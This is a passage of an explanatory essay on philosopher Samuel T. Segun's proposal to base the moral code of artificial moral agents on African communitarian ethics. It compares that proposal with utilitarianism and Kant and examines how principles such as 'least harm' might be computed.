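# Samuel T. Segun on African communitarian ethics for artificial moral agents

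## Who is Samuel Segun, and why does he want African ethics in machine ethics?

Samuel T. Segun is a philosopher and AI governance researcher who works on machine ethics, the study of how machines might make moral decisions and whether they can be moral agents. An artificial moral agent is a machine that makes decisions on moral grounds or is designed to act as if it did, and its builders have to find a moral code for it. So far most of the candidates have come from utilitarianism or Immanuel Kant's ethics. Segun asks whether the code could also come from sub-Saharan Africa, where many ethical traditions centre morality on a person's relationships with others. He has published a research programme for this and a set of principles for judging AI systems in use, but his listed works contain no finished design for a machine.

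Segun is a senior researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance in Cape Town. According to the center's profile of him, he took his first degrees at the University of Calabar in Nigeria and a PhD in computational and AI ethics at the University of Johannesburg. In 2021 he became a postdoctoral fellow at Stellenbosch University, where he led research on computational and data ethics, and he is a research fellow of an AI ethics group at the University of Pretoria. A good part of his career has been outside philosophy. He led work on a toolkit for the responsible use of AI in policing for a United Nations crime research institute, and has lately turned to AI safety. The University of Cape Town's *AI Safety in Africa* (2025) reports that he warned at a discussion that year that automation may cut short the growth African countries hope for from technology-enabled outsourcing.

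The works that bear on machine ethics are these:

- 2014: an article on the prefix "African" in philosophy, in which he attacked the "myth of unanimity", the habit of taking one African thinker's ideas for the shared outlook of a people.
- 2019: *New Conversations on the Problems of Identity, Consciousness and Mind*, a book, and *Making Afro-ethics Computational* (2019), a fifteen-minute talk on preparing African ethics for use in algorithms.
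- 2020: *From machine ethics to computational ethics* (2020), an article that marks off the practical work of making moral principles computable as a field of its own.
- 2021: *Critically Engaging the Ethics of AI for a Global Audience*, his introduction to a journal's special issue and his main case for a wider AI ethics.
- 2022 to 2024: three volumes as editor, on the ethics of AI, on African philosophy of mind and AI, and on AI policy in Africa.
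- 2024: *Are certain African ethical values at risk from artificial intelligence?* (2024), a paper that judges current AI systems by African values.

The Global Center also lists a piece called *Does it Matter Whose Values We Encode in AI?*, without giving a date. That question is central to the 2021 article.

### Kinds of moral machine

The philosopher James Moor distinguished four grades of ethical agent because a machine can matter morally without making moral decisions, and Segun adopts his distinction. An ethical impact agent merely has good or bad effects. A desktop printer is one, since a whistleblower may use it to print documents. An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into how it normally works, like a cash machine that asks for a code and pays out exactly the amount requested. An explicit ethical agent works out the best action in a dilemma by applying ethical principles,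 with no human involved at that point. Segun's examples are self-driving cars and care robots. A full ethical agent has qualities people usually ascribe to human beings, such as consciousness, free will and empathy, and others can hold it to account. An adult human is a full ethical agent, but in 2020 Segun knew of no artificial one.

The self-driving car is a doubtful example of an explicit agent. If it brakes for a pedestrian only because its makers trained it to brake for obstacles, its ethics are built in, much like the cash machine's. It is an explicit agent only if it weighs its options by a moral principle. Segun partly concedes this when he writes later in the same article that complex explicit agents do not exist yet. Still, machine ethicists mostly work on explicit agents, and these are the agents that need a moral code.

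In a note, Segun sets out three established ways to give a machine ethics. In the top-down approach, designers choose an ethical principle and translate it into rules. The standard illustration is Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. In the bottom-up approach, designers start from no particular principle, and the system learns fragments of ethics from data and gradually combines them into a whole, which may not match any existing theory. The hybrid approach uses both methods. For a hospital robot that looks after elderly patients, top-down designers might write a rule against deceiving patients, bottom-up designers might train the robot on thousands of nurses' decisions, and hybrid designers might do the training but keep the rule as a limit.

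Culture affects both top-down and bottom-up approaches. Segun repeats one of an earlier critic's objections to Asimov's laws, that the meaning of their terms depends on culture. "Harm" is an obvious example. In a bottom-up approach, someone still has to choose which culture's nurses supply the examples.

### Utilitarianism, deontology and Ubuntu

Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one expected to produce the most well-being overall, with everyone's well-being counting equally. Segun draws heavily on Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria. In a chapter of Okyere-Manu (2021), *African Values, Ethics, and Technology*, Metz describes utilitarianism as the dominant answer to the question of how to programme automated systems. It is attractive partly because, if pleasures and preferences come in degrees, a programmer can give them numbers and have the machine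 pick the option with the highest expected total. For example, a utilitarian car that must kill either one person or three will presumably kill the one.

Deontology is ethics based on duties and constraints, which hold even when breaking them would do more good. Kant bases his version on reason and autonomy. He holds that a moral agent governs itself by a law it can recognise through its own reasoning, free from the influence of desire. Deontology can also appeal to engineers, because a duty looks like a rule. When Segun surveyed the attempts to give machines an ethics, he found that they emphasised these two theories, with some more recent work on virtue ethics, which starts from good character.

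Ubuntu is a southern African moral outlook, often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) notes that writers on AI invoke it for the ideas that human beings depend on one another, that communities share responsibility, and that solidarity and care come first in morality. It is often offered as a corrective to Western individualism.

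Segun usually writes "Afro-ethics" or "Afro-communitarianism" where others write "Ubuntu". He says he "christened" the first term himself, and it covers more than southern Africa. In the 2024 paper he uses it for principles that are salient in the collectivist outlooks of a significant number of sub-Saharan peoples, and he warns against reading it as a claim about what all Africans believe. He also doesn't claim that other peoples lack such ideas. He compares the term to American football, which remains American although people play it elsewhere. "Afro-communitarianism" names the view within this body of thought that communal relationships are central to morality. He distinguishes two versions of this view and prefers the one that values those relationships for their own sake. Although he calls for more voices in AI ethics, he works from English-language texts of western, southern and eastern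 African origin and leaves out works of Francophone origin, which excludes a large part of the continent's own voices.

### The case for a wider AI ethics

Segun's 2021 article argues that social and cultural background shapes how people think about ethics, including the ethics of AI. Most of the scholars who have written on the subject are European or North American and work from Western traditions, but companies will deploy the resulting systems all over the world. Segun concludes that the field needs contributions from elsewhere, particularly Africa. The special issue that the article introduces collects six papers on topics such as artificial moral agency, personhood and social robots. Three years later, Segun argued more sharply that AI made mostly in the global north spreads the values of those societies, intentionally or not, and imposes them on users in Africa who had no part in choosing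 them.

Having more African engineers would not be enough to answer this complaint, because a diverse team can still be carrying out priorities that somebody else set. Researchers at Wits University in Johannesburg point out that machine learning is growing quickly on the continent, with offshoots of one training event, the Deep Learning Indaba, held in 27 African countries. They argue, much as Segun does, that diversity is also needed when people decide what counts as ethical AI.

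As evidence that moral judgements about machines vary with culture, Segun cites *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest study of how people want self-driving cars to behave. It reported the results of an online game that the researchers opened in June 2016. Each player saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. A session had thirteen such dilemmas. One was random, and the other twelve tested six preferences, with two dilemmas for each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Because it varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one changed the chance that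 players would spare a character.

They collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The preferences that stood out worldwide were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Young characters were 49 percentage points more likely to be spared than old ones. The researchers then scored the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents on all nine features and used an algorithm to group similar countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. In the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, the preference for the young was much weaker, and Segun connects this with the respect for elders found in collectivist cultures. Awad and colleagues report the same link across 87 countries, and find that people in individualistic cultures more strongly prefer to save more lives.

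So values vary, though mostly in strength, and the three leading preferences held up across broad regions. But the study offers limited evidence about sub-Saharan Africa. Only six of the region's nearly fifty states are among the 130 countries: Angola, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. In *Does AI Ethics Need to be More Inclusive?*, the philosopher Patrick Lin names Ethiopia and Namibia among those missing. The game ran in ten languages, none native to the region. The players were also self-selected. In the study's supplement, Awad and colleagues report about 2.3 million players and show that those who filled in a demographic survey were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties and thirties.

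The few African countries in the sample also did not group together. When the researchers divided the countries into nine smaller groups, South Africa was grouped with Britain and the United States, and Mauritius with India, while Kenya formed a group of its own. They left Nigeria out of that comparison because the cultural map they used did not classify it. The sample was made up of self-selected internet users, so it is too weak to show whether a shared African ethic exists.

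More important for Segun's purposes, Awad and colleagues also never varied how the player was related to the people in the road. They had found little effect of such relationships in earlier work, and they were already handling nine features at once. But a relational ethic holds that these ties carry moral weight, and players of any nationality could not act on that idea in a game involving only strangers.

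### From different values to encoded values

Even if a better survey found a distinct African pattern, it would not follow that engineers should build that pattern into machines. Players of the Moral Machine also tended to spare executives over homeless people, more strongly in countries with greater economic inequality. That difference between societies is real, but few would say it means cars should favour richer pedestrians. Awad and colleagues themselves do not think the public should have the last word, though they want manufacturers and policymakers to know what it prefers, partly because people will not buy cars whose rules repel them.

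The argument needs another premise, but Segun has reasons to avoid relativism, the view that the right values for a society are those most of its members hold. Relativism would be the quickest way to conclude that machines in Africa should follow African values. But Segun has written an article attacking the myth of African unanimity, so he could hardly appeal to what Africans as a whole believe. Relativism would also confine Afro-ethics to Africa, so a carmaker in Stuttgart couldn't use it as a guide for cars sold in Germany. Metz, who also wants African values in AI, rejects relativism. He writes that his case is not made "for reasons of relativism", because majorities can be wrong about right and wrong, as nineteenth-century Americans were about slavery.

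Metz instead suggests that any long-standing philosophical tradition probably contains some insight into the human condition that outsiders can learn from. This seems right, but it is a modest claim. It applies equally to Confucian and Kantian thought, so it only justifies considering African ethics. To justify programming African ethics into machines, its defenders have to show that it answers some particular question better than its rivals do. This is why Metz goes on to argue in detail that utilitarianism goes wrong, for instance by failing to respect human dignity.

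Segun is less clear about which premise he relies on. In 2020 he wrote that ethics is at some level "laced with subjectivity", which leans towards relativism. In 2024 he set out to show that two African values are worth defending, on the grounds that they are central to sub-Saharan ethics. That establishes their importance to the tradition but leaves open whether the tradition is right about them. His complaint about imposition is stronger, since people can object to having another society's values built into their tools without being relativists. But it supports giving users a say rather than adopting any particular code, and it would also apply to a machine running on Afro-ethics and exported to Brazil.

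Segun gives a better argument in a note to the 2021 article. He draws on the idea of testimonial injustice, which occurs when people give a speaker less credit than the speaker deserves because of prejudice about, say, race or accent. He adds that scholars have rejected indigenous knowledge, then celebrated it once European or North American anthropologists had adopted it. If something similar has kept African moral philosophy out of machine ethics, then the field has been ignoring arguments for bad reasons and should go back and assess them. This argument fits well with Metz's position, and it does not depend on the claim that a value is right for Africans because Africans hold it.

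## What does his relational ethics require, and how does it differ from utilitarianism and Kant?

In the 2024 paper on African values, Segun argues that we owe people respect because of their capacity to commune, meaning to take part in cooperative and caring relationships. He takes most of this from Metz, but adds older ideas about vital force and personhood that don't always fit with it.

### Two versions of relational ethics

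Many African ethicists agree that relationships are central to morality but disagree about why. One group, in which Segun places Ifeanyi Menkiti, Augustine Shutte and Motsamai Molefe, values them as the way to become a full person, an idea called relational personhood. Menkiti holds that people find the source of their humanity in their dealings with others, so nobody could become a person alone. Shutte describes the moral life as growing more fully human by entering more deeply into community. On this view, an act is right if it promotes communal relationships in a way that helps the agent grow. For example, a son should visit his mother in hospital because doing so makes him more fully human.

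Other ethicists, chiefly Metz, value communal relationships for their own sake. The son should visit because his mother is someone who can love and be loved, whatever the visit does for his character. Segun prefers this version because it does not reduce relationships to a means, it can support individual rights, and philosophers have already applied it to bioethics, law and politics.

The last reason is the best one. If people had to earn their moral standing by living well with others, those who lived badly might have no rights at all. In a chapter of Molefe and Allsobrook (2023), *Human Dignity in an African Context*, Metz makes this objection to Polycarp Ikuenobe, who thinks that people earn dignity through good conduct. Ikuenobe says that a community must not torture even a dangerous criminal, but Metz cannot see how Ikuenobe is entitled to say this if the criminal has earned no respect.

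### Identity and solidarity

Segun quotes Metz's principle of right action from a chapter in Boisen and Murray's *Distributive Justice Debates in Political and Social Thought* (2016). The principle is that an act is right if it prizes other people for their natural capacity to relate harmoniously. Otherwise it is wrong, especially if it prizes discord.

A harmonious relationship has two parts. People identify with each other when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the others do, and cooperate on shared goals. They show solidarity when they help each other out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Metz (2011) points out in *African Conceptions of Human Dignity* that each can exist without the other. Workers may identify with their firm's management without caring how the managers' lives go, and an anonymous donor to charity may help people without identifying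 with them. Metz thinks the combination is roughly what English speakers call friendship, or love in a broad sense.

Segun's account of identity is more demanding than Metz's, since it includes shared values and worldviews and a feeling of being assimilated to the others. His account could count against a dissenter who cooperates willingly but keeps her own religion. Metz's definition protects her better, because for him cooperation includes being open about its terms and letting others choose freely.

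Segun writes that we should pursue communal relationships as ends. But in *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory*, Metz (2025) says that his own ethic fundamentally requires respect for the capacity to relate, and that this respect sometimes permits very unfriendly acts. For example, a peacekeeper may shoot attackers who are trying to kill a woman for her ethnicity if that is the only way to save her.

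This distinction matters for rights. In *Strange Bedfellows*, Anthony Oyowe objects that no one can ground individual freedom in a theory that makes communal harmony the most basic value. A government trying to maximise harmony might ban interracial marriage to keep the peace. The ban is wrong if the basic value is instead each person's capacity to relate, because it interferes with that capacity in its most intense form, romantic love. So Segun needs Metz's formulation to support the rights he mentions.

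### Dignity, vital force and least harm

Dignity here means a supreme worth that demands respect, even when ignoring it would do more good. Kantians ground it in reason and autonomy, while Segun grounds it in both the capacity to commune and vital force. Vital force is traditionally understood as an invisible energy that comes from God and exists in everything, more in animals than in plants, and more in people than in animals. Segun mostly describes it in psychological terms. A person with plenty of it is lively, creative and growing, and someone who is depressed and unable to function has less. He thinks nobody can commune without vital force.

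Segun cites Metz's 2011 article in support of combining vitality and community, but Metz treats them there as rival theories and argues against vitality. Suppose researchers secretly watch a patient bathe and she has no way of finding out. Her vitality is unharmed, so it cannot explain why they have wronged her. The capacity to commune can explain it, because people cannot share a project when one of them does not know its terms. In the 2023 chapter, Metz adds that three hours of torture degrade a person more than three hours of drugged sleep, although the sleeper is at least as inactive.

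Segun says that a being can belong to a community as a subject, who relates to others, or merely as an object, to whom others relate. He uses this distinction to give dignity to people who cannot reason, since others can still care for them. (He also thinks it might let some machines into the moral community.) But people can care for dogs too, so he needs something else to set human beings apart, and he appeals to their greater vital force. In explaining this, he mentions consciousness, creative power and rationality, but some of the people he wanted to include lack rationality.

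Metz distinguishes people from dogs without appealing to vital force. He holds that a being has dignity only if it can both commune with others, as a subject, and be communed with, as an object. This requirement creates its own problem, because newborn babies and some people with severe mental disabilities cannot be subjects. Metz denies them dignity in the strict sense, but he gives them a high moral status because others can commune with them and are strongly disposed to do so.

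Another problem is that some people are livelier or more sociable than others, but few would accept that they have more dignity. Metz answers that everyone above a threshold has equal dignity, just as Kantians do to avoid ranking Albert Einstein above people of ordinary intelligence. Segun could say the same, but he sets no threshold. He even suggests, following Menkiti, that a psychopath lacks the capacity to commune, though by Segun's own test a psychopath whose mother loves him ought to qualify as the object of a relationship.

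Segun derives the principle of least harm from dignity. Harm is any injury to people or any action that can degrade their capacity to commune. If an action might harm others, the agent must choose the way that does least harm and does not degrade them. Humiliating someone in front of her neighbours would count as harm even if she soon felt better, because it damages her standing with them.

The table sets Segun's view beside the other two theories, largely as he describes them.

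| | Utilitarianism | Kant's ethics | Segun's relational ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What gives a being moral worth? | Being able to feel pleasure and pain or have preferences | Reason and autonomy | The capacity to commune, together with vital force |
| What makes an act wrong? | Another act would be expected to produce more well-being | It degrades a person's autonomy or uses the person merely as a means | It degrades someone's capacity to commune |
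| What is self-realisation? | Satisfying one's desires, or at least reducing pain | Governing oneself by reason | Becoming one with the community |
| What counts as harm? | Pain or frustrated preferences | Damage to someone's rational nature or autonomy | Injury, or damage to the capacity to commune |

The relational entry on self-realisation comes from the version of the ethic that Segun likes less. He returns to that version when he discusses dignity, so his final position combines both versions.

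### A care robot

An invented example shows where the theories differ. An 85-year-old woman lives alone, and her two children visit every week. The family buys a care robot that eases her pain and entertains her, and the children gradually stop visiting.

A utilitarian adds up the changes in well-being, so the visits count only through how they make people feel. Suppose the robot gives her 8 points a week, but she loses 3 from missing the visits. Each of her two children gains 2 points from the free time and loses 1 from missing her. The total is 8 − 3 + 2 × (2 − 1) = 7, so the robot is an improvement. Suppose the makers also offer a model that spends part of its time arranging visits. It gives her only 6 points, but the children keep coming and nobody loses anything. The utilitarian picks the first robot, by 7 to 6. If she lost 5 points from missing the visits instead of 3, the first robot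 would total only 5, and the utilitarian would pick the second.

A Kantian would ask whether the woman understands what the robot is and has freely agreed to it, and whether her family is using her merely as a means, perhaps to protect an inheritance. If she understands and agrees, most of the objection disappears, although her children still have a general duty to help others.

On the relational view, her consent does not settle the matter. She and her children used to do things together and look after each other, but now a machine meets her needs and they share less of their lives. She has lost chances to give care as well as receive it. A designer who accepted Segun's ethics would therefore have reason to choose the second robot despite its lower score. But respect for the capacity to relate also limits what the robot may do. It should not trick the children into visiting, or withhold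 comfort so that their mother needs them more, because the relationships Metz values are not ones that people have been manipulated into.

The example assumes that visits would fall, but a robot that took over the chores might leave families more time to talk. Naidoo (2026), in *Ubuntu, generative AI and machine-mediated relationships in South Africa*, asks more broadly what happens to relational personhood when people conduct much of their daily life through machines that simulate social life without sharing in it.

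### Metz's four objections to maximising utility

In "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", his chapter for Okyere-Manu's volume, Metz gives four arguments against programming machines to be utilitarian.

1. **Dignity.** A self-driving car is carrying two critically injured passengers and can reach the hospital in time only by running over a pedestrian. Killing one to save two would produce more well-being, but the pedestrian has a right to life.
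2. **Group rights.** A large foreign power enslaves a small African people to extract its minerals. If enough foreigners benefited, a utilitarian weapon would fight for the oppressors, but the people have a right to resist.
3. **Family first.** A household robot can save either the owner's mother or a visitor. A utilitarian robot would save the visitor if that did slightly more good, which is likely if the mother is old and ill. Metz thinks that it should save the mother, at least by default.
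4. **Self-sacrifice.** A hungry mother may give her food to her son even if she would benefit from it more. In the same way, a parent should be free to set a care robot to rescue a sick child first in a fire. A strict utilitarian would forbid both when they lower the total.

These cases count against act-utilitarianism, which applies the test of greatest well-being to each act separately. A rule-utilitarian, who looks for the rules that would do the most good if people followed them, could tell robots to put family first because families look after their members well. Metz believes many of his objections also apply to rule-utilitarianism, but he admits that showing this would take more work.

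Segun clearly shares the first objection. He says that degrading someone is wrong whatever the net consequences, and that dignity is alien to utilitarians. His position on the other objections is less definite. He cares about communities whose values technology companies ignore, but the rights he tries to justify belong to individuals. His account of solidarity includes altruism and willingness to serve others, which fits the fourth objection, though he does not argue for it. He puts relationships at the centre of ethics, but never says that a person's mother has a stronger claim on them than a stranger does.

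### Is least harm just negative utilitarianism?

A principle of least harm sounds very similar to negative utilitarianism, the view that we should minimise suffering rather than maximise happiness. Segun replies that utilitarians do not defend dignity and that by harm they mean pain or lost utility rather than damage to the capacity to commune.

Segun is right that his ethics and utilitarianism count different things, but a person could minimise damage to relationships just as a utilitarian minimises pain. Metz discusses a sheriff who can stop a mob from killing two innocent people only by framing and executing one innocent man. If the sheriff's duty is to minimise total degradation, he should frame the man, as a utilitarian would. To avoid this conclusion, the principle of least harm needs a firm limit on what anyone may do to a person.

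Segun's text supports both readings. He writes in one place that agents must minimise the extent to which they degrade others, and in another that they must not degrade others at all. The second reading fits better with his remarks about net consequences and gives him a good answer to the objection. But it makes least harm a criterion for choosing only among acts that degrade nobody, so anyone encoding the principle will have to deal with cases where every option would degrade someone, for which it offers no guidance.

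### How African is it?

Segun answers the charge that he treats many peoples as one by saying that "Afro-ethics" refers to widespread ideas, not a unanimous creed. This answers a crude form of the charge, but it covers disagreement among peoples better than disagreement among philosophers. He writes of "the African conception of dignity" as if there were only one, while Metz, in the 2023 chapter, counts six in recent African philosophy. They ground dignity in life force, good character, the capacity for good character, membership of the human species, membership of a community, or the capacity to relate. These conceptions lead to different conclusions, as the dispute with Ikuenobe over torture shows.

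Nyamnjoh (2025), in *Ubuntu in AI Ethics*, warns that writers on AI often reduce Africa's contribution to Ubuntu alone, and that invoking it uncritically risks tokenism. Segun at least draws on several thinkers and says which version he prefers. He should also present the resulting ethics as his own construction, as Metz does in saying that his theory does not represent any particular African people.

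In *Africanity of Thaddeus Metz's Relational Moral Theory*, Mofolo responds to critics who find Metz's version less African because it leaves out religion and metaphysics. Mofolo says Metz did this deliberately, to produce a theory that people inside and outside Africa could defend. Segun has a similar reason to leave out vital force, even if keeping it might make the theory seem more authentically African. He wants machine ethicists everywhere to take African ethics seriously, and few of them believe in vital force.

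The opposite complaint is that relational ethics is not uniquely African. Segun's comparison with American football answers this, at least as an objection to the label "African". But Andanda and Düwell (2024), in *Individualistic Versus Relational Ethics*, make a more serious criticism of Metz that also applies to Segun. They doubt that relational ethics differs much from the Western theories it is supposed to correct. They argue that Kant begins with vulnerable, fallible beings who share a capacity for understanding, and that people form a community by recognising each other's rights.

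### Is it different enough from Kant?

Segun calls Metz's principle deontological in form, and it closely resembles Kant's. Both theories require us to respect a capacity that gives people dignity, treat people as ends, and refuse to trade one person's dignity for a greater total of good. For Kant that capacity is autonomy, and for Metz it is the capacity to commune. Metz calls Kant an individualist because a person could have autonomy without reference to anyone else, whereas nobody can describe the capacity to commune without mentioning other people.

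The difference is real but smaller than the contrast between community and individualism suggests. Metz rejected grounding dignity in a person's actual relationships because a hermit or a prisoner in solitary confinement would then have no dignity. He grounded it instead in the capacity for communal relationships, which a hermit still has. He also accepts that only a rational or autonomous being can be the subject of such a relationship. So under both theories, most adults have dignity and many of the same rights. In 2011 Metz granted that Kantians can easily explain the rights he had used to test vitality as a basis for dignity, and he left open whether his theory was better than Kant's. He has since argued that it often is.

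The objection to utilitarianism that Segun most clearly shares doesn't distinguish him from Kant. Metz notes that Kantians also accept the arguments from dignity and self-sacrifice. Only the arguments from group rights and from putting family first may count against them. Kantians usually base a special duty to a particular person on a promise or accepted benefits, but Metz thinks a long shared life can create such a duty by itself.

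Segun's own example against Kant is a person who cannot reason but whom others can love. Kantians have some answers. Andanda and Düwell point out that rational capacities develop gradually and that Kantians can debate whether moral status comes in degrees. Still, the example shows that the two theories differ in what is basic to them. The care robot shows another difference, since a relational ethicist can object to an arrangement that everyone has agreed to. Segun would have a clearer case for a separate theory if he also adopted Metz's argument about family, but he would then have to say how much more a mother's life counts than a stranger's when a robot can save only one of them.

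## Could this ethics be built into a machine, and would the machine be a moral agent?

A robot can follow the principle of least harm only after someone has specified what counts as harm and how to compare harms. Segun calls this kind of work computational ethics. He has described three steps for doing it with African ethics and has worked on the first two. Even if a robot followed the principle, his writings give little reason to think it would be a moral agent.

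### Computational ethics as a field

Segun divides the ethics of AI into three overlapping fields. Robot ethicists ask whether people should build a given machine, how it affects those who live with it, and whether people owe it anything. Machine ethicists ask which moral theory suits a machine, how it should make decisions, and whether it could be conscious or a moral agent. Computational ethicists write the program and test it. For example, a robot ethicist might ask whether a self-driving car is safe to sell, and a machine ethicist might ask what a utilitarian car should do when its brakes fail. A computational ethicist would write the algorithm and test it in simulated crashes.

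He gives four reasons for treating computational ethics as a field of its own:

1. It is practical. People who have to write the code find out which principles are tractable, meaning that a machine can compute them in practice.
2. It takes on questions that robot ethicists usually leave out. For example, how would a machine notice that a situation raises a moral issue at all, and what should it do when it is unsure which moral view is right?
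3. It offers a way to handle principles that don't look calculable. Knowledge representation, a branch of AI, supplies methods for putting abstract concepts into a form that a program can reason with.
4. It brings together ethicists, logicians, programmers and roboticists, who otherwise tend to work apart.

Segun considers the objection that computer scientists and robot ethicists already do the work he assigns to a new field. He replies that the work requires a rich knowledge of ethics, which perhaps only a moral philosopher has. This is a good reason to include philosophers on the team, but it doesn't show that they need a new field. Machine ethics already seems to include this work. Segun himself lists the question of how to program machines to be ethical under machine ethics. He also says that researchers have already built systems that respond to moral theories, and cites Michael and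 Susan Leigh Anderson, whose article has "Machine ethics" in its title. Still, he is right to ask philosophers who recommend a principle for machines to show how a machine would apply it, and he needs to show the same for his own proposal.

### The three steps

In his 2019 talk on making Afro-ethics computational, Segun described three steps for giving a machine an ethics. The designers first choose an ethical system that can work with a top-down, bottom-up or hybrid approach. They then put it in analytic form by identifying its main concepts and how they fit together. Finally, they develop a syntax, or formal notation, and a utility function, which gives each possible outcome a number so that the machine can choose the outcome with the highest number. For lack of time, Segun covered only the choice of system and its analytic form. In 2024 he again left the practical method to future research.

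Segun concedes that Afro-ethics is "unstructured" compared with deontology and consequentialism (the family of theories that includes utilitarianism), and that this makes tractability a bigger problem. A utilitarian programmer starts with a single quantity, well-being, and a Kantian with a test for rules, while someone programming Afro-ethics starts with proverbs and several philosophers who disagree. Metz's version is an exception because he defines identity and solidarity fairly precisely. But his definitions refer to attitudes, such as helping people for their own sake, which a robot's sensors can't detect directly.

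*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) reports similar trouble with a single value, gratitude. The paper tests whether AI models learn the deeper values behind people's choices or only their superficial preferences. It adapts some of its values for an AI agent from W. D. Ross, a twentieth-century philosopher who listed basic duties such as justice and gratitude. It leaves gratitude out of the final data because it was less clear what a grateful assistant should do, and pilot results were poor. Gratitude is owed to a particular person for something in a shared past, so it is close to the values Segun wants to encode. One omission from one data set is only slight evidence, but it suggests that the difficulty is not peculiar to African ethics.

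Segun's call for a utility function is also odd, since he describes his preferred ethic as deontological in form. A designer could have the function measure damage to relationships rather than pleasure. But when a machine ranks options by a single total, enough small gains can usually outweigh one large loss, and dignity is supposed to prevent that.

### Scoring "least harm"

In the 2020 article, Segun illustrates the computational ethicist's job with the principle that right acts cause the least harm. The ethicist must state what the machine should count as least harm in every case. Segun doesn't attempt this himself. An invented example shows what happens when someone tries it with his later definition of harm as injury or damage to the capacity to commune.

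A robot serves dinner in a care home. One man shouts through every meal, and nine other residents have started eating alone in their rooms. The robot can secretly sedate him or leave him as he is.

Before scoring these options, the designer has to decide what counts as damage to a capacity. The nine residents can still relate to other people, but they have lost chances to do so. If only the ability counts, they are unharmed, and so is a prisoner in solitary confinement whose social skills survive it. If chances count too, almost everything the robot does harms or helps somebody. The wider meaning is closer to Segun's concerns, so suppose the designer adopts it. Sedation does the man 6 points of damage, because he can't join in anything and doesn't know why. Eating alone does each of the nine 1 point of damage.

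- Sedating him: 6 points of harm
- Leaving him as he is: 9 × 1 = 9 points of harm

A robot that minimises total harm will sedate him without his knowledge, but this decision depends on how many people come to dinner. If only five people had left the dining room, the harm of leaving him alone would be 5, and the robot would not sedate him.

Giving extra weight to harms that degrade someone would not fix this. With a weight of 10, sedation scores 60 and the man is safe in this home, but in a larger home the robot would sedate him as soon as more than 60 residents stayed away. A higher weight only raises that number. Segun says that degrading people is wrong whatever the net consequences, but no finite weight can express that rule.

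The alternative is a constraint: the robot first rules out every option that degrades somebody, then chooses the least harmful of the rest. *Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) makes the same distinction, between utilitarian systems that "optimize and balance" and deontological ones that need absolute boundaries. Under a constraint, the robot never secretly sedates the man, however many people eat alone. One advantage is that it has to look for a better option, such as asking him what is wrong or seating him beside a friend.

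But under a constraint, the nine residents go on eating alone if there is no better option. It is also rarely certain that an act will degrade someone. Even a joke at dinner might humiliate a resident, so a robot that avoided every such risk could hardly speak. The designer could permit acts with no more than a 1% chance of degrading anybody. But if the robot takes a 1% risk every evening, and the risks are independent, the chance that it degrades someone at least once in a year is 1 − 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 97%. A limit for the whole year would help, but the designer would still have to trade off the risk of degrading someone against the robot's usefulness.

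In some emergencies, every option will degrade someone. The designer could then have the robot minimise the damage, which again requires adding up harms, or have it call a person.

Finally, the robot has to recognise degradation. If the man had agreed that morning, calmly and with full understanding, to take a sedative when he became agitated, giving him the same pill would not degrade him. To tell the two cases apart, the robot would need to know what he had agreed to and whether he had understood it. Segun's writings don't settle the more basic question of whether to use a total or a constraint, which a designer needs to answer before writing any code.

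### Could a language model learn it instead?

Language models may remove the need for a formal syntax, because developers can give a model principles in ordinary English or train it on examples of the behaviour they want.

Forane, Ezugwu and colleagues (2026), in *An Ubuntu-Guided Large Language Model Framework for Cognitive Behavioral Mental Health Dialogue*, describe an attempt to build Ubuntu into a language model. They adapted two techniques from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change harmful habits and patterns of thought, to emphasise communal well-being, spirituality and interconnectedness. They then further trained an existing model on a set of dialogues they had built in simplified language. They also wanted the model to respect local customs, such as addressing older people as "Mama" or "Tata". Clinical psychologists reviewed the result, and Forane and colleagues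 report that the model held empathetic conversations that fitted both the therapy and the culture. They had not yet tried it with users.

This is some evidence that designers can convey a relational outlook by example, without writing out a utility function. But the tests assessed the quality of the conversation, the therapy and the cultural fit. A model could do well on all of these and still make the wrong choice about the man at dinner. An instruction to minimise harm while respecting dignity wouldn't settle his case either, because it doesn't specify which should take priority when the two conflict. The model would produce some answer, but its designers might not know why it produced that one.

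Models may also have learned a distorted picture of communal life. *Insidious by Design* (2026) reports that language models generated stories in which family sacrifice and duty to the community defined African characters, while white characters had individual projects and careers. If a designer instructed such a model to follow Ubuntu, its output might call for Africans to sacrifice themselves for their families, which is not what Segun or Metz means by respecting someone's capacity to relate.

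In the University of Cape Town thesis *Fully Moral Artificial Agents*, Moore (2024) proposes another way to train Ubuntu into language models. Developers already pay people to rate a model's answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, then train the model to favour highly rated answers. Moore suggests adding the health of the community to these criteria. But raters see one answer at a time, and damage to a community is often gradual. If a care robot makes each missed visit seem harmless, for example, a rater could not see the damage in any single answer.

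Moore combines Ubuntu with deontology and utilitarianism, partly because she finds it unclear how Ubuntu assigns value to actions. When the three conflict, she would generally have the machine follow duty first, then utility, then Ubuntu. In her example, a factory that employs much of a small town is dumping toxic waste. Duty and Ubuntu favour closing it, while a utilitarian might keep it open to avoid immediate hardship. The machine closes the factory because duty ranks highest.

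This ranking includes a firm constraint, but it comes from deontology. Ubuntu affects the outcome only when duty and utility don't settle the question, which may not happen often. Elsewhere Moore gives ubuntu a larger role by defining utility as communal harmony. However, a machine that maximised harmony would face the objection that it could ban interracial marriage to keep the peace. Segun needs the constraint itself to be respect for people's capacity to commune, and Moore doesn't show how to program that.

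### Can a robot belong to the moral community?

A moral agent can act rightly or wrongly and be held responsible for it. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe moral duties. A newborn baby is a patient but not an agent, and a machine might also be only one of the two.

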